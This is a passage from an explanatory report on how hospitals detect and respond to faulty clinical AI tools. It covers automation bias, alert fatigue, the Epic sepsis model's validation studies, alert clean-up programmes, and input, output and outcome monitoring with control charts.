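The main evidence against automation bias comes from a child-welfare hotline that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied in 2020. Its call workers were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong. They were handling real families' cases, so this finding deserves considerable weight when compared with experiments on written cases.

The usual explanation, that the workers had independent information about each family, can't be the whole answer, because Jabbour's clinicians also had the history, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and they reviewed the case before they saw the score. Their cases were hard, and even on their own they chose the right treatment only 62% of the time. Information helps most when it leaves the user confident enough to disagree. A hotline worker who has just heard a detailed allegation may have stronger grounds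 for rejecting a low score than a doctor has for rejecting "pneumonia likely" based on an ambiguous X-ray. The consequences also differed, since a wrong decision at the hotline could leave a child in danger, while Jabbour's participants received a $50 gift card whatever they answered.

Counting the cases where clinicians agree with a tool's wrong output can overstate automation bias, because they may have made the same error without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists' final diagnoses matched the wrong output in 93 of the 120, but in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the software. The same slides were hard for both, and the software induced at most 12 of the errors.

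Doctors may also adopt less of a tool's output than experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from physicians who did and did not have the chatbot's help in a real-world trial. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the researchers planted no errors in that comparison, so it doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a bad assessment.

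The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. That seems right, so a deployer cannot take a figure for automation bias in mammography and apply it to a benefits office.

### Why complaints and overrides stay low

It is hard to tell when a faulty tool should be withdrawn, because users who follow it produce hardly any sign that it is faulty. For example, a tool might handle 1,000 cases a month and get 20 wrong. If staff reject 5% of its correct outputs and 20% of its wrong ones, which is about how often Dratsch's least experienced readers were not misled by a wrong suggestion, they record 53 overrides. A fault then raises the number of wrong outputs from 20 to 100. Overrides rise to 65, while the wrong outputs that staff accept rise from 16 to 80. A manager who saw the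 override rate move from 5.3% to 6.5% could easily attribute it to a new group of trainees.

If staff rejected every wrong output, overrides would rise from 69 to 145 and someone would ask why. The override rate therefore works best as a warning where automation bias is weakest, and a deployer rarely knows in advance how prone its staff will be to that bias.

Real overrides can also wrongly suggest that the software is at fault. The totals from the lung pathology trial imply that the pathologists' final diagnosis differed from the software's in 393 readings, and that the software was right in 366 of them. Only 27 of its 120 errors would have shown up as overrides. A committee reviewing such a log would read about 14 mistaken overrides for each one that revealed a fault. Sánchez notes that a high override rate can also mean that users are tired of alerts.

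Errors of omission leave even less evidence. When the tool fails to warn of sepsis, the nurse has no warning to override. She can complain only if she later learns that the patient had sepsis, and by then the patient may be on another ward.

Accuracy checks can miss the same errors. If the pathology department measured the software against the diagnoses that pathologists finally signed, the 93 wrong outputs they had agreed with would count as correct. To catch them, the department needs evidence that the software did not influence, such as a second reading by someone who has not seen the output, or the later course of the disease. Statistical monitoring needs the same kind of evidence.

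The hotline workers showed good judgement, but a worker who rejected a wrong score could protect one child without telling anybody that the software was broken. An override is useful as a warning only if the worker can give a reason, such as "score doesn't match the family's record", and somebody compares the reasons from different cases. Three similar notes in a week may show more than the monthly override rate.

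### Remedies and how well they work

Having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's output is the most intuitive remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first, particularly when it came with an explanation. But in Chanda's study, all the physicians committed to an answer before seeing the model's, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the model's answer differed from theirs.

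In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders by asking 70 US physicians to work through written cases with a custom version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw its analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and those using conventional resources scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. The trial did not include deliberately wrong advice. Deferring to the model helps when it scores about as well as or better than the physicians it advises, as it did here, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the model has broken.

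Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses often repeated the physician's. When physicians answered first and then gave their answers to the AI, all three of their initial diagnoses reappeared in its list in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Sharing the physician's answer first makes the AI a poor check on it, so the software should not receive that answer until it has produced its own.

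Recording a clinician's answer before they see the AI's output is probably more useful for later review than as a defence against automation bias. If the system stores that first answer, the AI's output and the final decision, the deployer can find every case in which the tool changed the clinician's mind and have an independent reviewer check a sample. In Everett's trial, scores on final diagnoses and next steps improved in 52 of 146 such cases and worsened in 12. A jump in worsened cases after an update would be a much more specific warning than a change in overrides. Recording the first answer adds a step to every case, which an emergency department may accept for a few kinds of decision and refuse for the rest.

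Warning cues may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training saw ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so their separate effects are unknown. The traffic light also depends on language models, so if the patient's data are at fault, such as when a laboratory result is missing, all four models may work from the same incomplete record and the light may stay green.

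A deployer can check whether staff catch a tool's errors by slipping seeded test cases into their work, each with a known answer and a deliberately wrong or missing output. Dratsch, Qazi and Jabbour used essentially this method, so there is good reason to think it can measure automation bias. Their studies did not test whether regular seeding makes staff more watchful. The cases should come from archived records, because a false "low risk" on a live patient could do real harm. Suppose nurses recognise 21 of 30 archived sepsis cases without the tool, but only 12 of 30 comparable ones when it wrongly shows no warning. The hospital then knows that a silent failure of its alert would leave patients worse off than having no alert at all, which it could not have learned from an override log.

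Hiding the output on a random sample of live cases gives the most realistic comparison, though users may react to the missing output. Jabbour and colleagues tested a more selective version in their second group. The system withheld its wrong scores and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". Accuracy recovered only partly, from 50% to 55%. Unneeded treatments returned to their unaided level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, against 31% when they worked alone. All of them had ticked a box to confirm that a withheld score meant nothing about the patient, but some apparently still read it as a negative result or concentrated on the conditions whose scores they could see.

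A deployer that hides output should therefore hide everything the tool shows about the selected case, and check how staff interpret the missing output. It also has to justify withholding a tool that may be helping, which is easier for a worklist of routine reviews than for a sepsis alert. Hiding output also yields few cases when the condition is rare. If a department sees 2,000 patients a month, 2% have sepsis and the hospital hides the alert for 5% of patients, the hidden group will contain about two septic patients a month. The hospital would need a year to collect about 24 cases this way, but it could test its staff on 30 archived cases within a week.

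## Alert fatigue and the pausing of alerts

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to warnings because too many of them are false or need no action. Staff dismiss warnings without considering them, including correct ones, which is nearly the opposite of the mistake that automation bias causes. Alert fatigue is also easier for a deployer to notice than automation bias, because staff complain and dismissals accumulate in the log.

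*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites earlier research in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of pop-up alerts. It also mentions a large health system where pop-ups appeared to hospital staff 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of their time in total. That averages less than five seconds per alert, which is hardly enough time to reconsider a patient's care.

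A high dismissal rate does not prove fatigue. Suppose 13 of every 100 warnings are correct. A nurse who checked every patient carefully would correctly dismiss the other 87. A nurse who dismissed 96 would miss at least nine real cases. To tell these situations apart, the deployer has to know how many warnings were correct.

### Why most warnings about a rare condition are false

As the opioid screening example showed, even a fairly accurate tool can produce mostly false warnings when the condition is rare, because people without it greatly outnumber people with it. The same formula applies to the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report a prevalence of 4.1% there, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%:

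- correct warnings, as a share of all patients = 0.041 × 0.60 = 0.0246
- false warnings, as a share of all patients = 0.959 × 0.17 = 0.1630
- positive predictive value = 0.0246 ÷ (0.0246 + 0.1630) = 0.13

Out of 1,000 patients, 41 develop sepsis, and the model flags about 25 of them. It also flags 163 of the 959 who do not. About 13% of flagged patients therefore develop sepsis, which matches the published figure.

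Higher sensitivity would hardly help. If the model caught every septic patient with the same specificity, its positive predictive value would rise only to 20%. For half the warnings to be correct at the present sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 97.4%, which means wrongly flagging fewer than 3% of patients without sepsis instead of 17%.

Running the tool only on patients at higher risk raises the prevalence but may not improve the positive predictive value, because specificity can fall at the same time. At the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, sepsis was about twice as common among patients over 69 as among all patients. But specificity in that group was 68%, compared with 88% overall, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The positive predictive value was 13.7% for older patients, slightly below the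 overall 14.5%. Older patients have many conditions that resemble sepsis on a chart, which probably explains much of the drop in specificity.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, after developing and testing it on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

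At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Staff would therefore have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The paper originally gave this number as 15, and the journal corrected it in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021).

The researchers also reported the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents and related studies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

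Clinicians often learned nothing new even from a correct warning. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. So about one flagged hospitalisation in 38 involved a patient whose treatment was late. That ratio is probably closer to how useful the alert seems on a ward than the one in eight that involved sepsis. A clinician whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed at another hospital said of its sepsis alert, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

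One reason may be that the model relied on signs of doctors' suspicion. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests.

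Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that should precede real use. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but doctors and nurses should have a higher one with fewer false warnings. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, the same 183 that the researchers cite as evidence of its weakness. That is about four patients a week over the study period, a real benefit if staff act on the warnings, but the hospital would have had to look at about 150 flagged patients a week to get it.

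The word "hypothetical" is hard to accept, because Michigan Medicine had itself adopted the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range. Harris Health, a public hospital system in Houston, also used 6 on Epic's recommendation and displayed the alert to doctors and nurses, for whom Epic's statement advises a higher setting. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 emergency visits at Harris Health in 2023. Sepsis followed within six hours of only 7.6% of the alerts. Among flagged patients who had sepsis at some point in their stay, half the alerts came after it had begun.

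Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and of little clinical use. A hospital that compares its own results with a supplier's should therefore first check that both define a case the same way.

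### Michigan's pause in April 2020

The university had already paused the alerts once before those results appeared in June 2021. It did so in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that the model was alerting too often.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' complaint against alert data. They collected scores from hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, and counted at most one alert per patient per day at a threshold of 6. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Total alerts rose by 43%, but the share of patients with an alert more than doubled, from 9% to 21%. A nurse would notice the increase in that share,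 because she has roughly the same number of patients whether or not the hospital is full.

Wong and colleagues attribute the larger share of flagged patients to the cancellation of planned surgery, which left the hospitals with sicker patients on average. Dataset shift is another plausible explanation, since a model from 2018 could not have learned from COVID-19 patients. But the researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear from their counts whether it got worse.

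Cancellations cannot explain the whole increase. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have been 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The hospitals also had 410 more alerts a day, which must have come from new patients with high scores or from rising scores among the rest. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, so some of these alerts may well have been correct. Positive predictive value may even have risen while the alerts became harder for staff to cope with.

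The pause was still defensible. Many hospitals built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection, as Wong and colleagues note, so a correct warning about a patient with a severe viral infection could trigger a routine that did not suit the patient. Nurses also had less time to respond. But a pause also means missing the late-treated patients the model might have found, about four a week at the 2018–19 rate. The study does not cover what happened to septic patients while the alerts were off. Epic declined to comment on the study, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*.

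Version 1 was triggering alerts at Michigan again by the time the hospital changed to version 2 in November 2024, although the university's own researchers had published version 1's weaknesses three years earlier.

### How much the second version improved

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022, with a different statistical method and the option for each health system to adjust the model to its own past patients. In the 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 encounters at four US health systems just after each had switched, while version 1 ran silently for comparison. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

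| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

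Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and threshold. At the same sensitivity, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, roughly double version 1's 7% to 14%. It also performed well when the researchers tested it against the time clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Among the septic patients it flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. Version 2's alerts are therefore much more likely to give doctors information they don't already have.

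Because of the variation between sites, an alert threshold that works at one hospital may not suit another. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases in Michigan, but at Emory the threshold that caught 60% was 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases, and Emory would have had far more false warnings with Michigan's. The model did worst at the two large specialist centres, whose patients had more complicated illnesses and often developed sepsis later in their stay.

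The table also overstates the model's performance at Michigan. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they were included, the alert would give a usable warning in about 42% of cases instead of 60%.

All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that installs it as supplied. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. They did not study whether the new version saved lives. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations were still using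 version 1.

### Counting patients and counting predictions

The same model can look accurate in a report and unreliable on a ward because there are two ways to count its errors. Suppose a patient without sepsis has a score that rises above the threshold four separate times during a five-day stay. A patient-level analysis takes his highest score and counts one false warning. A prediction-level analysis compares each prediction with what happened in the following hours and counts four.

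The Tufts researchers applied both methods to version 2 on the same 31,951 hospitalisations from 2024, with a threshold of 25. The model ran silently, so it could not affect staff decisions.

| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The patient-level method favours the model. For septic patients, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

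The prediction-level figure can also mislead, since it depends on how far ahead the analyst looks. The Tufts researchers looked eight hours ahead, so they would count an alert ten hours before sepsis as false even if it helped. They also used the model without local adjustment. In the four-system study, which adjusted the model locally, the prediction-level AUC over 12 hours was between 0.75 and 0.85, well above 0.62. Nurses at a hospital that silences repeat alerts would also see fewer than 24 false pop-ups for each true one. Still, a committee that has read only a patient-level report should expect nurses to describe much worse performance, and would be wrong to dismiss their complaints because the report looks good.

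### Reducing alerts without removing the model

A hospital with too many alerts can usually try several things before it switches off the model, and the simplest is to raise the threshold. Among the 1,000 Michigan patients above, the model correctly flags about 25 and wrongly flags 163. Suppose a higher threshold reduces sensitivity to 45% and raises specificity to 92%. The model now correctly flags 18 patients and wrongly flags 77. Positive predictive value rises from 13% to 19%, and staff get 86 fewer false warnings, but they lose the warning for about six more patients with sepsis. The hospital has to decide whether avoiding 14 false alerts is worth one lost warning, a tradeoff that positive predictive value alone does not show.

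A higher threshold also delays some of the remaining warnings, because a rising score takes longer to reach it. It may also remove a larger share of warnings for some groups than for others. At the threshold of 25, version 2 caught 67% of septic patients over 69 at Tufts but only 35% of those under 34. The younger group had just 54 cases, so the second figure is uncertain. But if young patients do tend to score lower, a higher threshold could remove many of the few warnings the model gives for them.

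Fewer warnings could in principle lead to more treatment. If staff respond to 50% of the warnings from an alert that catches 80% of cases, 40% of cases get a response. If they respond to 80% of the warnings from an alert that catches only 60% of cases, 48% get a response. These response rates are invented, and a hospital would need to measure its own before relying on this argument.

Hospitals can silence repeat alerts about the same patient for some hours without changing the threshold, as San Diego's system does after a nurse responds. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence would substantially reduce the number of alerts, though it did not make them more accurate. They recommend the practice.

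In the Tufts simulation, pausing alerts for eight hours lowered the prediction-level AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions were above the alert threshold, compared with 2% to 3% later, and 72% of sepsis cases occurred in the first 12 hours. A false alert soon after arrival could therefore silence the model when the patient was most likely to become septic. The simulation cannot show how many of these patients staff were already watching because of the first alert, so the real loss may be smaller. A hospital could reduce the risk by allowing a new alert if the score rises sharply during the pause, but it should test that rule on its own data first.

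Another option is to send the alerts to different people. Epic usefully suggests this in its reply to the Michigan study, and the Houston researchers likewise suggest testing separate thresholds for nurses and doctors. At the 2018–19 rate, Michigan's alert flagged about 22 hospitalisations a day. If a rapid response team spent 15 minutes on each, it would need five and a half hours a day and would find two or three patients with sepsis. That is a lot of work, but it would spare ward nurses the interruptions, and the team would get better at telling real cases from false ones. A hospital without such a team would have to set one up first.

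Finally, the hospital can replace the interruptive alert with a passive display, such as a coloured flag in the chart or a list of high-risk patients. Clinicians in Khan and Schnipper's study asked for flags, and for less urgent alerts to be batched so they could clear them when they had time. In the four-system study, staff would have to evaluate between four and eight patients to find one who developed sepsis at any point in the stay, so a watchlist may suit the model better than an alert that requires immediate action. But people may not look at a passive display. A nearly unavoidable alert, like the one in Strom's drug-interaction trial, gets a response but can delay urgent treatment.

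### Programmes that removed or redesigned alerts

The University of Rochester Medical Center in New York tried several of these changes in turn on one alert and measured the results. The alert used a simple rule rather than AI. It popped up as soon as staff opened the chart of any patient with possible COVID-19 symptoms, with a message to order infection precautions. The hospital introduced it in a hurry at the start of the pandemic, with no plan for reviewing or removing it. By 2022 it was the most frequent pop-up in the health system, at a median of 8,206 a week. Yet only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had the right precautions ordered.

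In October 2022, the hospital added a button for staff who were not on the patient's care team. Alerts increased, probably because the button let staff bypass the warning without suppressing it, so it appeared again when they next opened the chart. In February 2023, the hospital raised the alert threshold from one symptom to two. Alerts fell, but so did the share of symptomatic patients with precautions, from 23% to 14%. That drop is consistent with a higher threshold missing more patients, although other conditions may have changed over the same months.

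In March 2023, the hospital removed the pop-up from its emergency departments, inpatient wards and urgent care. Instead, when a clinician ordered a COVID-19 test and marked the patient as symptomatic, the system added the precautions to the same order. Alerts fell to 1,449 a week, more than 80% below the starting level, and the share of patients with precautions rose to 61%. Clinicians had ordered precautions about 20 minutes after the test on average, and now ordered them slightly before it.

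The comparison had no control group, and changes in testing or vaccination may have contributed to the improvement, but it was large and immediately followed the redesign. The new version appeared when clinicians were already thinking about COVID-19 and filled in the precautions for them, whereas the old one only told them to order precautions. Clinicians tend to accept pre-filled answers, which is how an advisory tool can take over a decision. That tendency was useful here because the precautions were nearly always appropriate. Pre-filling an order for antibiotics would be riskier, because a model can wrongly suspect sepsis. Even this removal was partial, because outpatient clinics kept the pop-up so they could move possible COVID-19 patients into rooms quickly.

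In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee began a broader clean-up of its alerts through a programme named Clickbusters, which the centre's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) describes as a grassroots effort against alert fatigue. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes a ten-step process in which volunteers reviewed an alert's data and the clinical evidence for it, discussed possible improvements with the people concerned, and tested changes before putting them into use. The centre offered training and made the work a game to encourage participation.

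Participants in a programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviewed about a fifth of the hospital's rule-based alerts in two three-month rounds, removing some and changing when others appeared. The hospital reports 71,227 fewer "interruptive" alerts a week, a reduction of 15%. "Interruptive" must be a mistake, because before the programme only 42,982 of the 488,425 weekly firings from Vanderbilt's 419 alerts interrupted anyone. The 15% fits the total number of firings, most of which were passive notices, so it is weak evidence of how many interruptions staff were spared. The evaluation measured how often alerts fired but not what happened to patients, so it cannot show whether any of the lost warnings mattered.

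Both hospitals had unusual resources for this work. Rochester had recently invested in specialists who understand both clinical work and software, and Vanderbilt has more than 80 doctors trained to build and maintain alerts. Elsewhere, old alerts tend to stay in place. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including clinicians, members of the committees that approve alerts and a member of the information systems team. Committee members said they strongly preferred too many alerts to too few, because a missed case could lead to patient harm or a regulator's citation. They were reluctant to add new alerts but seldom changed or retired existing ones, and a single change could take months.

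The same people disagreed about what counts as success. Clinicians wanted alerts that told them something they didn't know, while the information systems employee thought an alert that users accepted 20% of the time was "really good". About 430 of the people the researchers contacted did not take part, so the interviews cannot show how common these views are, even at that hospital. But the interviews do describe a system in which fatigue could persist for years without anyone having to act on it. According to one of the hospital's clinical leads, users could report a problem with an alert only through a comment box, and most of the comments were very angry.

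## Deciding when a tool should be stopped

Michigan paused its sepsis alert because nurses complained, but users often don't notice when a tool goes wrong without obvious signs. A deployer therefore needs to take its own measurements and decide in advance which results would make it stop the tool.

An institution can monitor four things: the data going into the tool, the scores coming out, what users do with those scores, and what later happens to the patients or cases. Faults usually show up first in the inputs and last in the outcomes. But the earliest evidence is also the weakest, because a change in the inputs may not affect anyone's care, whereas a rise in missed cases clearly does.

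### How soon each kind of monitoring can reveal a fault

Monitoring a tool's inputs can reveal a fault within hours. If a data feed breaks, software can count the values missing from the next batch without waiting for patient outcomes. A gradual change in the inputs may take weeks to distinguish from ordinary variation.

A tool's outputs can reveal a complete failure within a day, because the number of scores drops to zero. A shift in the average score, or in the share of cases above the alert threshold, may take a week or two to become clear. Such a shift matters more than most changes in inputs because it changes who gets a warning. However, it doesn't show whether the tool or the patients have changed. Some serious faults leave the outputs looking normal. For example, if the software attached every score to the wrong patient, the distribution of scores would stay the same.

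Users' reactions to a failing tool are hard to predict. A nurse may report a problem on the first shift, or the rate at which users override the tool may barely change for months. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, point out that users may notice a failing tool before monitoring detects it. Users may also know that a tool is no longer useful even though it is still accurate, which accuracy measures would not show. A specific complaint is therefore a good reason to check the tool's inputs and outputs.

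Outcomes arrive late for several reasons. The predicted event may take hours to happen, as with sepsis, or months, as with death from cancer. The deployer then has to learn about it, and some events never reach its records. Davis and colleagues warn, for example, that their figures may miss patients who were readmitted to a different hospital. The deployer also needs enough cases to tell a real decline from chance.

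### Mayo Clinic's Control Tower

Mayo Clinic's experience shows that a small team can catch many problems by checking only a model's inputs and outputs. In 2018 the clinic introduced a model called Control Tower at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota. It predicts which inpatients need palliative care, which relieves symptoms and distress in serious illness. The model uses 126 inputs and ran about 80,000 times a day.

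Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe two years of monitoring in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*. Four members of the data science team took monthly turns checking a monitoring page every Monday and Thursday, usually for five to ten minutes. The page compared the past two weeks of scores and inputs with the training data, tracked missing values and showed how often the model had run each day.

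Most of the errors the team found were technical, such as a database that stopped responding during nightly updates. A subtler error arose when the hospitals adopted a new laboratory code for troponin tests, which detect heart damage. The model's data feed did not recognise the code, so the tests seemed to be gradually declining among the hospitals' patients. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input. Retraining would have been the wrong repair, because the model would have learned from a gap in the records as though it were a fact about patients.

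The page marked an input in red when it differed from the training data at the 5% significance level. With 126 inputs, about six would turn red by chance even if nothing had changed, so the team had to judge which ones mattered. They ranked the inputs by importance to the model and discussed doubtful cases by email. Faust and colleagues acknowledge that one person might ignore a 5% shift that another would act on immediately. They suggest using control charts to agree on limits in advance but don't propose any.

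Faust and colleagues never collected outcomes. They had planned a data feed that would show which patients actually received palliative care, but other work took priority. The average predicted risk rose by 0.005% a day, which they call functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the average rose about 3.7 points over two years, which is considerable for a model that gives most patients a score near zero. Without outcomes, the team couldn't tell whether the patients had become sicker or the model had drifted.

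### Penn Medicine's model in the pandemic

At Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, checking a model's inputs and outputs could have revealed a fault months before outcomes did. The model estimates the chance that a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days. Since January 2019, a risk of at least 10% has prompted doctors to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, preprint) examined 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020.

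Before the pandemic, the model flagged 58.8% of the patients who died within 180 days. From June to December 2020, it flagged 42.3%. The patients' ages, illnesses and overall death rate had hardly changed, but about a quarter of appointments were now remote, and the share with no recent laboratory tests had risen from 17.7% to 24.1%. The model's average predicted risk was 1.5% for appointments without recent tests and 14.0% for the others. Some patients without tests were probably healthier, but others may have stayed at home to avoid infection, and the model could not distinguish between them.

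Missing tests seem to explain only part of the decline. If those two averages had applied in both periods, the extra missing tests would have lowered the overall average risk from 11.8% to 11.0%. The actual average fell from 13.2% to 11.0%, so missing tests would account for a little over a third of the drop. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured changes may have contributed.

A weekly count could have shown in the summer of 2020 that the share of appointments the model flagged had fallen from about 35% to 28%. A hospital that monitored only deaths would have found the problem much later, because the full 180-day result for a June appointment was not available until December. By then the scores had begun to return to normal, presumably because patients had resumed routine care.

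The choice of outcome measure also mattered. The later journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports no marked decline in overall discrimination (the model's ability to rank patients by risk) or in calibration (the match between predicted risks and how often the event occurs). A committee that checked only these two measures could have concluded that the model was fine even though it was missing more of the patients who died. Hospitals should therefore also measure performance at the threshold that triggers the prompt.

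Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports Parikh's view that the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. The article says the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, but that figure appears to be the drop in the share of appointments flagged. The preprint reports that sensitivity fell by 16.5 percentage points.

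### Control charts

Weekly results go up and down even when a tool is working properly. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, helps to separate this ordinary variation from a likely fault. The deployer plots a measure over time and draws limits around its usual value that it should rarely cross by chance. A common choice is three standard errors above and below. For a proportion such as positive predictive value, the lower limit is:

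- standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]
- lower limit = p − 3 × standard error

Here p is the usual value and n is the number of alerts in the period.

Suppose an alert has a usual positive predictive value of 20% and produces 100 alerts a week. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, so the lower limit, three standard errors below the usual value, is 8%. A fall to 12% in one week would not trigger an alarm. With 400 alerts a week, the standard error is 2 points and the limit is 14%, so the same fall would trigger one.

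A hospital with 100 alerts a week would take 13 weeks on average to detect a lasting fall to 12%, because each weekly result would have only about an 8% chance of being below the 8% alarm threshold. If the hospital pooled its results over four weeks, it would have 400 alerts and nearly a 90% chance of an alarm in the first full period after the fault. It can easily run a weekly chart as well, which is better for detecting a sudden collapse. If the true value fell to 4%, the weekly chart would raise an alarm in the first week about 95% of the time.

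A hospital could instead set the weekly limit at two standard errors, which is 12%. The chart would then have about a 45% chance each week of catching the same fall. But a tool that is working properly would trigger a false alarm in about 1.3% of weeks, so a hospital with 20 such tools would have a false alarm roughly every four weeks. That may be tolerable if an alarm only starts an investigation.

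Control charts don't work well with few alerts. If a week has fewer than 36 alerts, the three-standard-error limit in this example is below zero, so the chart would raise no alarm even if none of the alerts were correct. Davis and colleagues note that small organisations may be unable to tell drift from noise, and suggest exploring whether they could monitor tools jointly through the networks that hospitals use to exchange records.

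A control chart detects change, so a tool that was poor from the start can stay within the chart's limits indefinitely. The deployer therefore also needs to set a minimum acceptable level of performance. The deployer should keep the baseline fixed, because a baseline recalculated every month can fall along with performance, and a slow decline may then not trigger an alarm.

A large drop in a tool's performance may have nothing to do with the model itself. At Vanderbilt, clinicians using a model of suicide risk had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to show suicidal behaviour. In early 2021 that number rose to 136. Davis and colleagues explain that the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group, the number was still 22. Restricting the tool to that group might be reasonable, but rolling back the model would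 not help.

### Why a useful tool can look faulty

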